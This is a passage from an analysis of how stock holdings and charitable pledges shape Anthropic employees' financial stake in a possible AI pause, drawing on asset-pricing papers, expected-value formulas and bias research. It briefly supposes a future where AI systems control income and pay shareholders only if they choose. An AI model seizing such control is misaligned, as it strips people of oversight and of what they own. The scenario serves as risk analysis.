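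Extinction would make every investment worthless. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) puts the return on both stocks and bonds at minus 100 percent in that case. Owen therefore can't protect himself by selling Anthropic stock and buying government bonds. If he cares only about himself, fear of extinction gives him a reason to spend more now, but no reason to prefer one investment to another. So we can't infer that the Anthropic employees who kept their stock in the February 2026 tender thought extinction unlikely.

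If people lose control of AI but survive, a share is harder to value because it is a claim on a company's profits that depends on courts able to enforce it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, first assumes that human-owned companies control the income from AI, then considers the case in which AI controls it. In that case, shareholders could collect profits only if the AI systems let them.

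Staff would probably still get something for their stock if a government nationalised their company. Chow and colleagues think a government might well seize a company that built transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, to spread the benefits. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, so Owen might receive close to the market price and lose only the future gains. But officials could lower that price first by restricting sales or cancelling contracts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. If the government paid a fair price for the company, staff would hold cash, so a later pause would cost them nothing.

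Mass unemployment could make shareholders very rich, though not necessarily those at AI companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models an economy in which labour's share of income falls towards zero, and capital's share rises towards 100 percent, once AI can do all essential work. In this model, the share paid for AI services also falls towards zero, so owners of machines and computers gain more than companies that sell access to models. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so the companies it rents from might gain more than its employees.

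This outcome may also be a long way off. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and hardly affects unemployment.

In a market crash, Owen's shares might lose 80 percent of their value while food and rent cost about the same. He could lose his job in the same month, because his salary and his savings depend on one company. A pause wouldn't prevent such a crash and might cause one.

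### OpenAI's warning about money

OpenAI warned its early investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Its operating agreement also said that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the agreement told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Such language protects a company from disappointed investors, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expected.

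The warning makes sense if AI produces enough for everyone to have whatever they want. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) point out in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that an extra payout would then be worth nothing to an investor, just as it would be after extinction. But some things would stay scarce however much the machines produced. Only so many people can own a house on a particular beach, and people would probably still use money to decide who gets it. Owen's stock would then improve his chances of getting such things, even if he didn't need it for food or medicine.

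### Whether markets price the risk

Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates should be high if investors expect AI either to kill them or to make them rich. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer soon would rather borrow and spend now. Either way, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. In the simplest version of the theory, each extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one percentage point to the real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

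The US ten-year real interest rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues thought this was far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within a decade. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth forecasts.

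Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster AI progress. On the standard theory, this means the releases made investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, though neither is an obvious reaction to faster progress.

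If the gains from AI are unequal, interest rates could be low even when investors expect transformative AI. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. If Maresca is right, we can't infer from low interest rates that investors dismiss transformative AI, and we can infer little about how much they fear extinction.

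Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that the hope of large profits raises them, but the risk of extinction lowers them, and so do higher interest rates, which make distant profits worth less today.

Andrews and Farboodi's mathematics also implies that if a company reduced the risk of extinction, the market would not give its shareholders any special reward. Suppose a share and a bond both pay out in 2036. Extinction before then would make both worthless, so the risk lowers both prices by the same proportion and doesn't change the ratio between them. A company that reduced the risk would therefore raise the value of every long-lived asset, including its rivals' shares.

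For example, if a pause cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 5, and investors fully believed it, the chance that any asset would pay out would rise from 90 percent to 95. That would raise prices by 5.6 percent. If the pause also cut the company's value by 40 percent if people survive, its stock would still fall by about 37 percent.

### When a pause pays a selfish shareholder

Suppose Owen cares only about himself and fears a catastrophe that would kill him and make his stock worthless. Let *p* be the probability of that catastrophe if Anthropic doesn't pause, and *V* the dollar value he puts on surviving, apart from his stock. Let *E* be the stock's value if there is neither a catastrophe nor a pause, and *L* the amount by which a pause would reduce it.

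Without a pause, his expected payoff is

(1 − p)(V + E)

If a pause reduces the probability of catastrophe by *d*, his expected payoff is

(1 − p + d)(V + E − L)

The second is larger than the first, so the pause pays, if

d > (1 − p)L / (V + E − L)

Ten percent is a reasonable probability to try. It is the bottom of the range Nolan reports for Anthropic's chief executive, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentions another Anthropic employee who put the odds of extinction above 10 percent. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

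Suppose Owen has $5 million in stock and would lose half of it in a pause, slightly more than the 40 percent assumed earlier. If he values survival at $13 million, the pause would have to cut the risk by 14.5 percentage points to be worth it to him. The whole risk is only 10 points, so he would oppose even a pause that made AI perfectly safe. If he values survival at $20 million, the pause is worth it only if it removes the risk completely. At $100 million, a cut of 2.2 points is enough.

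The stock's value affects this calculation in two ways. If the stock were worth $10 million and a pause still cost Owen $2.5 million, the required cut would fall from 14.5 points to 11, because a catastrophe would destroy more of his wealth. But a pause would normally cost him more if his stock were worth more. If it cost him half of the $10 million, the required cut would rise to 25 points. As long as a pause takes the same fraction of the stock's value, and *V* stays the same, owning more stock always raises the required cut.

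Even someone who cared only about the stock should welcome some pauses. If a pause removed the risk entirely, it would raise the stock's expected payoff whenever the percentage fall in price was smaller than the original chance of catastrophe. At a 10 percent risk, the six-month unilateral pause in the earlier example would qualify because it lowers the price by 7.5 percent, but the two-year coordinated pause, which lowers it by 14 percent, would not.

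The formula assumes that Owen still holds the stock when the catastrophe comes. If he expects to sell it and enjoy the money first, he doesn't lose that money in the catastrophe, and the required cut becomes L/V. That is 19 percentage points if he values survival at $13 million, and 2.5 at $100 million. The financial reason to prevent a catastrophe is therefore strongest for people who can't sell before it happens.

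### What survival is worth

The value of survival, *V*, is estimated from people's choices about small risks. Jones writes that American agencies use about $10 million or more per life when they set safety rules. At $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. This doesn't mean anyone would accept $10 million to die. Applying the figure to large risks is also doubtful, because most people couldn't pay the $1 million it implies for avoiding a 10 percent risk.

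Owen could, and he would probably pay more. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that people value a year of life more as they can spend more, because extra money adds less to a rich person's life and death would take more away. How fast that value rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks. One common assumption, called log utility, is that each doubling of spending brings the same extra benefit. Another is that the benefit approaches a ceiling, no matter how much a person spends.

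The next table applies both assumptions to an employee who faces a 10 percent risk and would lose half their stock in a pause. It assumes they spend the stock evenly over 40 years, on top of $100,000 a year from other sources. As in Jones's paper, average American spending is $40,000 a year and a year of an average American's life is worth six times that. The $44 million holding is the average at Anthropic.

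| How much extra money matters | Required cut in risk with $5 million in stock | Required cut in risk with $44 million in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally, V = $13 million | 14.5 points | 56.6 points |
| Each doubling of spending adds the same benefit | 4.0 points | 6.3 points |
| The benefit approaches a ceiling | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

In the last row, the richer employee needs less persuading. More money would do little for them, and the main thing they can still lose is their life. Wealth could therefore make a selfish employee more cautious, but only if they want money for their own comfort. Someone who plans to spend the money on a cause that could absorb billions may be closer to the first row.

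Jones asked a similar question about society as a whole. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. With log utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If the benefit of money instead approaches a ceiling, as in the version used in the table, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is best not to start under either assumption.

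Medical advances change these results because they extend lives, and the value of staying alive doesn't fall as people get richer. When Jones assumed that AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the largest one-time risk worth taking rose from 4.9 percent to 29 percent, still assuming a ceiling on the benefit of money. An employee who expected such cures would also see their delay as a drawback of pausing. On Jones's figures, a two-year delay adds about one percentage point to the average person's chance of dying. It adds less for an engineer in their thirties, whose risk of death is much lower.

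Jones left out the option of waiting until AI becomes safer, though he acknowledged that waiting might be best. "The AI Dilemma", a follow-up post for effective altruists, added pauses to his model. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

### AI stock as insurance against AI

An engineer who expects AI to take their job has another reason to keep AI stock, since it could pay well just when their wages disappear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) uses this idea to explain why investors pay so much for AI companies. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he warns in the preface of minor mathematical errors, so its numbers are best treated as illustrations.

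In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the ordinary household's share of it, which leaves the household 25 percent poorer. The dividends of AI companies more than triple. Households value a payment most when they are poor, so they bid up AI stocks in advance as insurance. If such a leap has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, AI stocks trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times. If one leap in five ends in extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because the insurance has no value to households in those cases.

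The household can't insure itself fully, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI stock and don't sell it to the public. Chen suggests that some calls to slow AI may come from people in this position, who would bear the losses but couldn't share enough of the gains. He concedes that his formal result is wrong as written and holds only if extinction is left out. If the idea is right, staff at AI companies are among the best-insured people in the economy, and so have less reason than their neighbours to want a pause.

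Insurance also makes each dollar of stock more valuable to its owner. If Owen expects to lose his salary and so values each dollar of stock twice as much, the effect is the same as doubling both *E* and *L*. With survival worth $13 million, the required cut in risk rises from 14.5 points to 25. If he instead expects AI to bring abundance, so that extra money would be worthless in half of the futures he survives, the required cut falls to 7.9 points.

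But a pause may also delay the loss of Owen's job. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that race to build up wealth before AI replaces their labour. A pause would give Owen more time to do this. If it cost him $2.5 million in stock but kept him in a $400,000 job for two extra years, his net loss would be $1.7 million, and the pause would have to cut the risk by 9.4 points to make up for it. That is just under the whole risk, so a pause that made AI almost perfectly safe would now be worth it for him.

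### Losses that fall on other people

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling explained how this can tempt the owners of an indebted company to gamble. Suppose a company owes lenders $80 million. A safe project would bring in $100 million, leaving $20 million for the owners. A risky one has an even chance of bringing in $150 million or $20 million. The risky project would bring in only $85 million on average, but the owners' average share would be $35 million, because the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed.

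At an AI company, the public is in a similar position to the lenders, except that it receives no interest for bearing the risk and never agreed to bear it. The comparison fails for extinction, because the shareholders die too, but it fits much better for a disaster that most people survive.

If an AI system helped someone release a virus that killed 1 percent of the world's population, about 80 million people, and Anthropic's stock became worthless, Owen would still have a 99 percent chance of surviving. His potential loss of life in the formula would therefore shrink from *V* to 1 percent of *V*. If the chance of such a disaster were 10 percent, a pause that halved the value of his stock would have to cut the risk by 86 percentage points if he valued survival at $13 million, or by 64 points if he valued it at $100 million. Neither is possible, because the risk is only 10 points to begin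 with, so he would oppose any pause that cost him this much, even one that was certain to prevent the disaster.

Few people are this selfish, and a little concern for others changes the result a great deal. The calculation can include that concern by adding what Owen would give for other people's survival to *V*. In the extinction case, where his own survival is worth $13 million, valuing the life of each of the world's 8 billion people at one cent would add $80 million and lower the required cut in risk from 14.5 points to 2.4. At a dollar each, the required cut would be 0.03 points. Jones handles future generations in the same way, by adding a term for how much people today value their welfare.

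People can oppose a pause out of concern for others. Owen might worry about patients who would die waiting for new medicines, or believe that a unilateral pause would hardly reduce the risk because a rival would build the same system. He might also want his stock to fund charities, though the money couldn't help prevent a catastrophe if it arrived afterwards.

A selfish employee may have little reason to fight for a pause even when it would benefit him. Suppose Owen values his own survival at $100 million and a pause would cut the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. After his loss on the stock, the pause is worth $2.9 million to him. If speaking up raises the chance of a pause by one in a thousand, doing so is worth about $2,900 to him, far less than he would lose if he lost his job over it. If he also values every other life at a dollar, speaking up is worth about $400,000 to him.

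## Whether charitable pledges weaken the stake

About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds more, and the seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares. An employee who has given shares away no longer loses money on them if a pause lowers the price, but the charity might, and the employee may care about that too.

### The donation match

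Under this donation match, Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee, according to Canelakes. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who doubted that his stock affected him much, says relatively early staff can have up to half of their equity matched and later staff up to a quarter. The less generous terms reportedly apply to people who joined from 2025 onwards.

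The programme is a formal contract, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists among the agreements that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. Thomas describes his own pledge of half his equity as legally binding. Pledged stock must go to 501(c)(3) organisations, which are tax-exempt charities under American law that can't support political candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Thomas has since wondered whether pledging was a mistake, because political giving might do more good than the tax savings and the match. Because of these limits, an employee who wanted to fund a political campaign for a pause would have to pay for most of it with unpledged stock.

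Staff can pledge shares long before they can hand them over, and the lockup stops many of them from giving away most of their stock until the spring. Some of that stock will then go into donor-advised funds. Donors give up ownership when they contribute and normally get their tax deduction immediately, then recommend later which charities should receive the money. The funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay in them for years.

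Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion at $95 a share, which would bring in roughly $53 billion in matches. At the listing price of $83, the figures are about $20 billion and $46 billion. For the matches to be 2.3 times the pledges, about two thirds of the pledged stock would have to qualify for the 3-for-1 rate.

The $20 billion that Anthropic's staff have pledged is less than a tenth of the $232 billion they hold in options and restricted stock units, and the larger figure excludes shares they already own outright. Even if everyone keeps their pledge, staff as a group would lose more than nine tenths as much from a fall in the share price as they would have without the programme.

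OpenAI's staff have less freedom to give stock away. They need the company's permission to donate units directly. Without it, they have to wait for a tender offer, sell, pay the tax and donate what is left. At a 20 percent capital gains rate, $1 million of units that cost the employee nothing would leave $800,000 for charity. Someone who donates stock held for more than a year directly to a public charity normally avoids that tax.

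### What a pledge does to one employee's stake

Mara, a hypothetical engineer who joined Anthropic in 2023, holds 100,000 shares, worth $8.3 million at $83 each. If the price halves, she loses $4.15 million. If she had pledged half of her shares at the 3-for-1 rate, she would keep 50,000 and lose $2.08 million in the same fall. Charity would be due to receive her other 50,000 shares and 150,000 from Anthropic, and the fall would reduce their combined value from $16.6 million to $8.3 million. The next table adds a later employee with the same number of shares, who can have only a quarter of them matched, at 1-for-1.

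| Pledge | Employee's loss if the price halves | Charity's loss | The pledge enlarges the stake if a dollar for charity is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.15 million | None | – |
| Half, matched 3-for-1 | $2.08 million | $8.3 million | 25 cents of the employee's own money |
| A quarter, matched 1-for-1 | $3.11 million | $2.08 million | 50 cents of the employee's own money |

The last column follows from a short formula. Let *f* be the fraction of her stock that Mara pledges and *m* the number of shares Anthropic adds for each one. Let *w* be the value she puts on a dollar for charity, compared with a dollar of her own. Her stake, as a multiple of what it would be without a pledge, is

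(1 − f) + f(1 + m)w

This is less than 1 if *w* is less than 1/(1 + m), which is a quarter at the 3-for-1 rate. If Mara values a dollar for charity at 10 cents, the pledge reduces her loss from $4.15 million to the equivalent of $2.9 million. Her loss grows to $6.2 million if she values it at 50 cents, and to $10.4 million if she cares about the charity's money as much as her own.

The same threshold determines whether she would want to pledge. By pledging, she gives up a share worth $83 so that charity gets four, worth $332. If she is thinking only of what the money can do, pledging is worthwhile exactly when she values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents. So people who pledge because they care about the causes end up with a larger stake in the share price. A pledge weakens the stake of someone who made it for another reason, such as pressure from colleagues or a wish to look generous.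 A tax deduction can also be a reason to pledge, but its value usually depends on the share price on the day of the gift, so it gives people another reason to want a high price.

Wealth probably changes *w*. An employee with $1 million may want most of it for a house, while one with $44 million may find that the last $20 million would do little for them but a great deal for a charity. The early staff who qualify for the 3-for-1 match tend to be the richest, so for many of them a pledge may well enlarge the stake.

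### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

The founders have promised more but are less tightly bound. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, they together own about 1.69 billion shares. Their pledge to give away 80 percent was worth $112 billion at the listing price; the headline figure uses an earlier private price. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much, or to whom. TechCrunch left the founders' pledges out of its total. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

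A founder who can revoke a pledge can also decide who bears a loss. Suppose a founder has $20 billion, roughly the average, and plans to keep $4 billion and give away the rest. If a pause halves the share price and the founder still gives 80 percent, they keep $2 billion and charity gets $8 billion. They could instead keep $4 billion and give away $6 billion, so that charity bears the whole loss. Or they could drop the pledge and keep everything, in which case the pledge never reduced their stake. Outsiders can't know in advance which they would do. With a binding pledge to give 80 percent, the founder would bear a fifth of any loss, though the $4 billion they expect to keep is still a large fortune.

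Anthropic has also set aside 5 percent of its own shares for a Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and gives AI's disruption of workers' jobs as an example of a problem it could address. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the fund, the founders' pledge and the staff programme together bring the stock intended for the public good to about a fifth of the company.

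Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund for each 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes reports that the fund started with 846.8 million shares and, citing TechCrunch, that the baseline is the $83 listing price. At that price the fund's stock was worth $70 billion. The next step would be at about $124.50. If the price reached that level and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund would have nearly 1.2 billion shares worth about $148 billion, more than double its value at $83. If a pause kept the price just below that step, the fund would not receive the extra stock, worth about $42 billion.

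No employee owns this money, so the fund does not reduce what staff would lose in a pause. It may even give people without stock a reason to care about the stock's price. For example, a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust who expects the fund to help millions of unemployed workers could be reluctant to see it shrink. This incentive is weaker than it would be under an automatic formula, because the board can decline to add stock.

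### Whether colleagues' pledges already supply the incentive

Thomas accepts that having donations that depend on Anthropic's success creates bias. But he argues that his own stock adds very little to this bias, because his colleagues have pledged far more to causes much like his. He estimates that he would have 99 percent as much altruistic incentive for Anthropic to succeed if he owned no stock, and thinks that most readers of the LessWrong discussion are in a similar position.

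The arithmetic supports him if he has an ordinary holding. At $83 a share, the pledges and matches in TechCrunch's estimate are worth about $66 billion. Mara's pledge and its match are worth $16.6 million, or one part in 4,000 of that. If she cared about just 2.5 percent of her colleagues' giving ($1.7 billion) as much as her own, her pledge would still add only 1 percent to her altruistic stake.

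The argument is weaker for the richest staff and for people who support unusual causes. An early employee with $1 billion in stock who pledged half at the 3-for-1 rate would be responsible for $2 billion, or 3 percent of the whole pool. If only a tenth of the pool went to causes this person valued, their $2 billion would be almost a third of that money. Pollard interviewed Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a group that funds research on wild animal welfare and had connected with a couple of Anthropic employees. An employee who cared mainly about wild animals couldn't count on the rest of the staff to fund that work.

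Even where Thomas is right, his argument only partly defends holding stock. It shows that one altruist can't escape the incentive by refusing equity. But the $66 billion exists because thousands of people accepted equity and pledged some of it, so a company that paid everyone in cash would remove most of the incentive for all of them. His argument also covers only the money meant for charity. The half of Mara's stock that she keeps for herself has nothing to do with her colleagues' pledges, and it is still $2.08 million of her own money if the price halves.

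If all $66 billion of the charitable money went to charities that save a life for every $5,000, halving it would mean about 6.6 million fewer lives saved. A pause that cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million people in expectation, counting only those alive today. So an altruist should accept the loss for any pause that cuts the risk by more than about 0.08 points. The true threshold is probably lower, because charities would run out of such cheap ways to save lives. By comparison, Owen, the selfish engineer who valued his survival at $13 million, needed a cut of 14.5 points before he would give up half of his $5 million in stock.

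Someone who wants to spend the money on AI safety could reach a different answer. If they believe $33 billion of safety research would cut the risk by two percentage points, they should oppose a pause that destroyed that money unless the pause cut the risk by more. But they would need to be confident that the research could start in time, and much of this stock can't move until the spring. A pause would also give the research more time to work. The charitable stake is most likely to matter when an employee is unsure whether a pause would help, because a small bias in that estimate could then determine whether they support one.

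### When the recipient sells

A charity stops depending on Anthropic's share price as soon as it sells the stock. A donor-advised fund can sell years before it makes a grant, and hold the cash or invest it elsewhere. If the fund that receives Mara's gift and the match sells all 200,000 shares at $83, it has $16.6 million in cash, and a pause the next day costs it nothing. Mara loses only on the 50,000 shares she kept, so her stake is half of what it was before the pledge, however much she cares about the charity.

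The matching shares don't prevent a quick sale. Pollard reports that Anthropic makes the match in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's prospectus, this stock generally converts to ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

Donors may still prefer to wait. At February's price of about $24, those 200,000 shares would have raised $4.8 million, less than a third of their value at the listing. An altruist who wants to give as much as possible on average may accept risks that someone saving for retirement would avoid. Thomas believes that many colleagues who could sell stock early used the proceeds to exercise more options, because tax rules made this a powerful way to increase their later giving. If so, their altruism increased their exposure to Anthropic stock.

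However, Thomas's own point about shared causes is a reason to sell. If his favourite charities depend on tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic stock, they could lose most of their future income at once. Any additional Anthropic stock would lose value just when they most needed money, so they should value a dollar in other investments more highly.

A charity can also get its money before the stock is free to trade, if somebody else takes over the exposure. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written when Anthropic was private and worth about $60 billion, describes such an arrangement. In its example, an employee called Alice wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. She contributes $25,000 of stock and Anthropic adds $75,000 under the match. An outside donor with cash set aside for charity then takes over the $100,000 interest in the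 stock and gives MATS $100,000 in cash straight away. The exposure passes to the donor, who presumably has no say in whether Anthropic pauses. Alice benefits less from the swap if she also cares about the donor's causes.

### Charities with a stake in Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a New York Times report that Pollard cites. They also founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety.

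Transferring the stock to a nonprofit removed the couple's personal financial interest, but they may still have a charitable one. If the nonprofit still holds the stock and supports causes they care about, a pause would leave less money for those causes. If it has sold the stock, a pause would cost it nothing. The couple haven't named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold or whether it funds groups that take positions on a pause.

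Ties between funders and the company can also be personal. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he was leaving Open Philanthropy partly because the organization would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its grants, given his marriage to Anthropic's president. He planned to stay on its board for the time being. He also wrote that he had publicly said he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of his family's stock if it had any effect. His case shows that a large conflict of interest doesn't determine what a person will argue for, but he did not expect everyone to be reassured.

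Some charities are already planning for the money. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment for a supply of mobile phones so that it can reach many more people. If a charity expands like this and the stock then falls sharply, the donations it expected may never come. But the charity has no influence over whether Anthropic pauses, so its dependence on the share price is mainly a problem for its own budget.

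An AI safety group may have such influence. Imagine one that tests frontier models and spends $10 million a year, $6 million of which comes from funds that Anthropic employees set up. If the group reports that a model is too dangerous to release and Anthropic's stock loses half its value, those funds could have only half as much to give, and the group would lose $3 million a year. The group would therefore have much the same conflict of interest that Scholl saw in evaluators who own stock. A group that used such money to campaign for a pause would lose income if it succeeded, although it might then need less.

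A group that sells donated stock at once protects its current grant, but next year's grant still depends on the stock its donors own, and those donors may dislike reading that their employer should stop work. A single cash gift large enough for several years would leave the group freer to publish bad news than the same sum in yearly instalments. Shorb told Pollard that effective altruists, who try to direct money to the causes where it does the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But a group with ten donors who all work at Anthropic would still depend on one company's share price.

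Charities that keep Anthropic stock could lose money in a pause, but they have little power to vote for or against one with their shares. The Class N shares from the match generally carry no votes. Among the filed contracts, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Anthropic's chief executive vote the shares of two charitable shareholders.

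## What research says about money, judgement and speaking up

Outside AI, researchers have studied whether a financial stake changes what people believe and what they are willing to say. The experiments on belief mostly use mock lawsuits and company valuations, and the studies of speaking up are mostly about accounting fraud.

### Biased judgement in people who want to be accurate

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students a mock lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They paired the students and randomly made one the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading it (the answer was $30,560). Their course grades depended partly on the settlement they negotiated, but they also earned money or credit for a good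 guess, so they had a reason to be objective. Plaintiffs still guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average.

Other students in the experiment first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was only $4,676, and 4 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of those who made no list. Warning people about the bias had not worked in earlier experiments, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

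An AI company could try the same exercise. Before Lena judged whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, she would write down the best evidence that the model could help. But the exercise worked on students who had just taken on their roles, and it might be less effective for someone who has owned stock for years.

The bias seems to arise because people evaluate information selectively (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*), and stock might mislead Lena in the same way. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so it isn't confined to students.

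The size of this bias is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated a 1995 experiment in which some participants learned their role before reading the evidence and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew their role from the start settled less often, as in the original, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication a success, and found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements. An evaluator at an AI company always knows which result would suit their stock before they read the evidence, so the experiment gives some reason to expect a bias but little idea of how large it would be.

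### Taking a side and being paid for it

The students had both a side to argue and something to gain from winning. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to separate the two. They put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value, earning an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

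Some agents received a flat fee of $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some could win further business from the client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even the agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their client did well, were biased.

The agents also underestimated their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. This is a reason to be cautious about Drake Thomas's report that his Anthropic stock hardly affects him. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for how conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing.

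Thomas also thinks that social surroundings distort people's views far more than equity does. In another experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent the same flat fee. Some agents never met their client, and others spent a few minutes talking with theirs about home towns and hobbies. These conversations made no significant difference either. Being on one side seems to have been enough to bias people, which suggests that AI staff paid entirely in cash would still lean towards their employer's view.

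Professionals show this bias too. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, telling some that the company had hired them and others that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 percent. Safety tests are most open to this bias when they are similarly ambiguous, and an evaluator who works for someone other than the developer might judge them more strictly.

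This research doesn't rule out an effect from $5 million in stock. The experiment on pay had 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also involved much less money. An agent paid by results earned 50 cents for each $1 million change in the price, while Owen loses almost $50,000 for each 1 percent drop in Anthropic's stock.

### When people disclose a conflict

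Disclosure is a common remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people don't discount biased advice enough even when they know about the adviser's conflict. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict, both because they feel they have given fair warning and because they expect listeners to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations in further experiments.

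Suppose Lena thinks a model has a 4 percent chance of causing a disaster. She has disclosed her stock and expects her colleagues to double any figure she gives, so she tells them 2 percent. If they raise it by only half, they will think the risk is 3 percent. They would have been better informed if she had disclosed nothing and said 4 percent.

Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the harm. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) doubt that the encouraging results apply outside the laboratory. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obviously lying on purpose. A safety evaluator with stock is more likely to be sincere and slightly wrong, which is harder for a listener to correct than a deliberate lie.

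People inside an AI company would also learn very little from disclosure. Lena's colleagues already know that she owns stock, and they own it too, so they may share the bias they should be discounting. An outside regulator would learn more from the size of her holding, but would still have to guess how much it had affected her judgement.

### Stock options and silence about fraud

An employee who judges the danger correctly might still keep quiet about it. The best-known evidence that stock discourages employees from speaking up comes from *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). The paper examines whether companies accused of misreporting their finances gave ordinary staff more stock options, and whether those options discouraged whistleblowing.

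Posner (2016) summarises the figures, which cover 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011.

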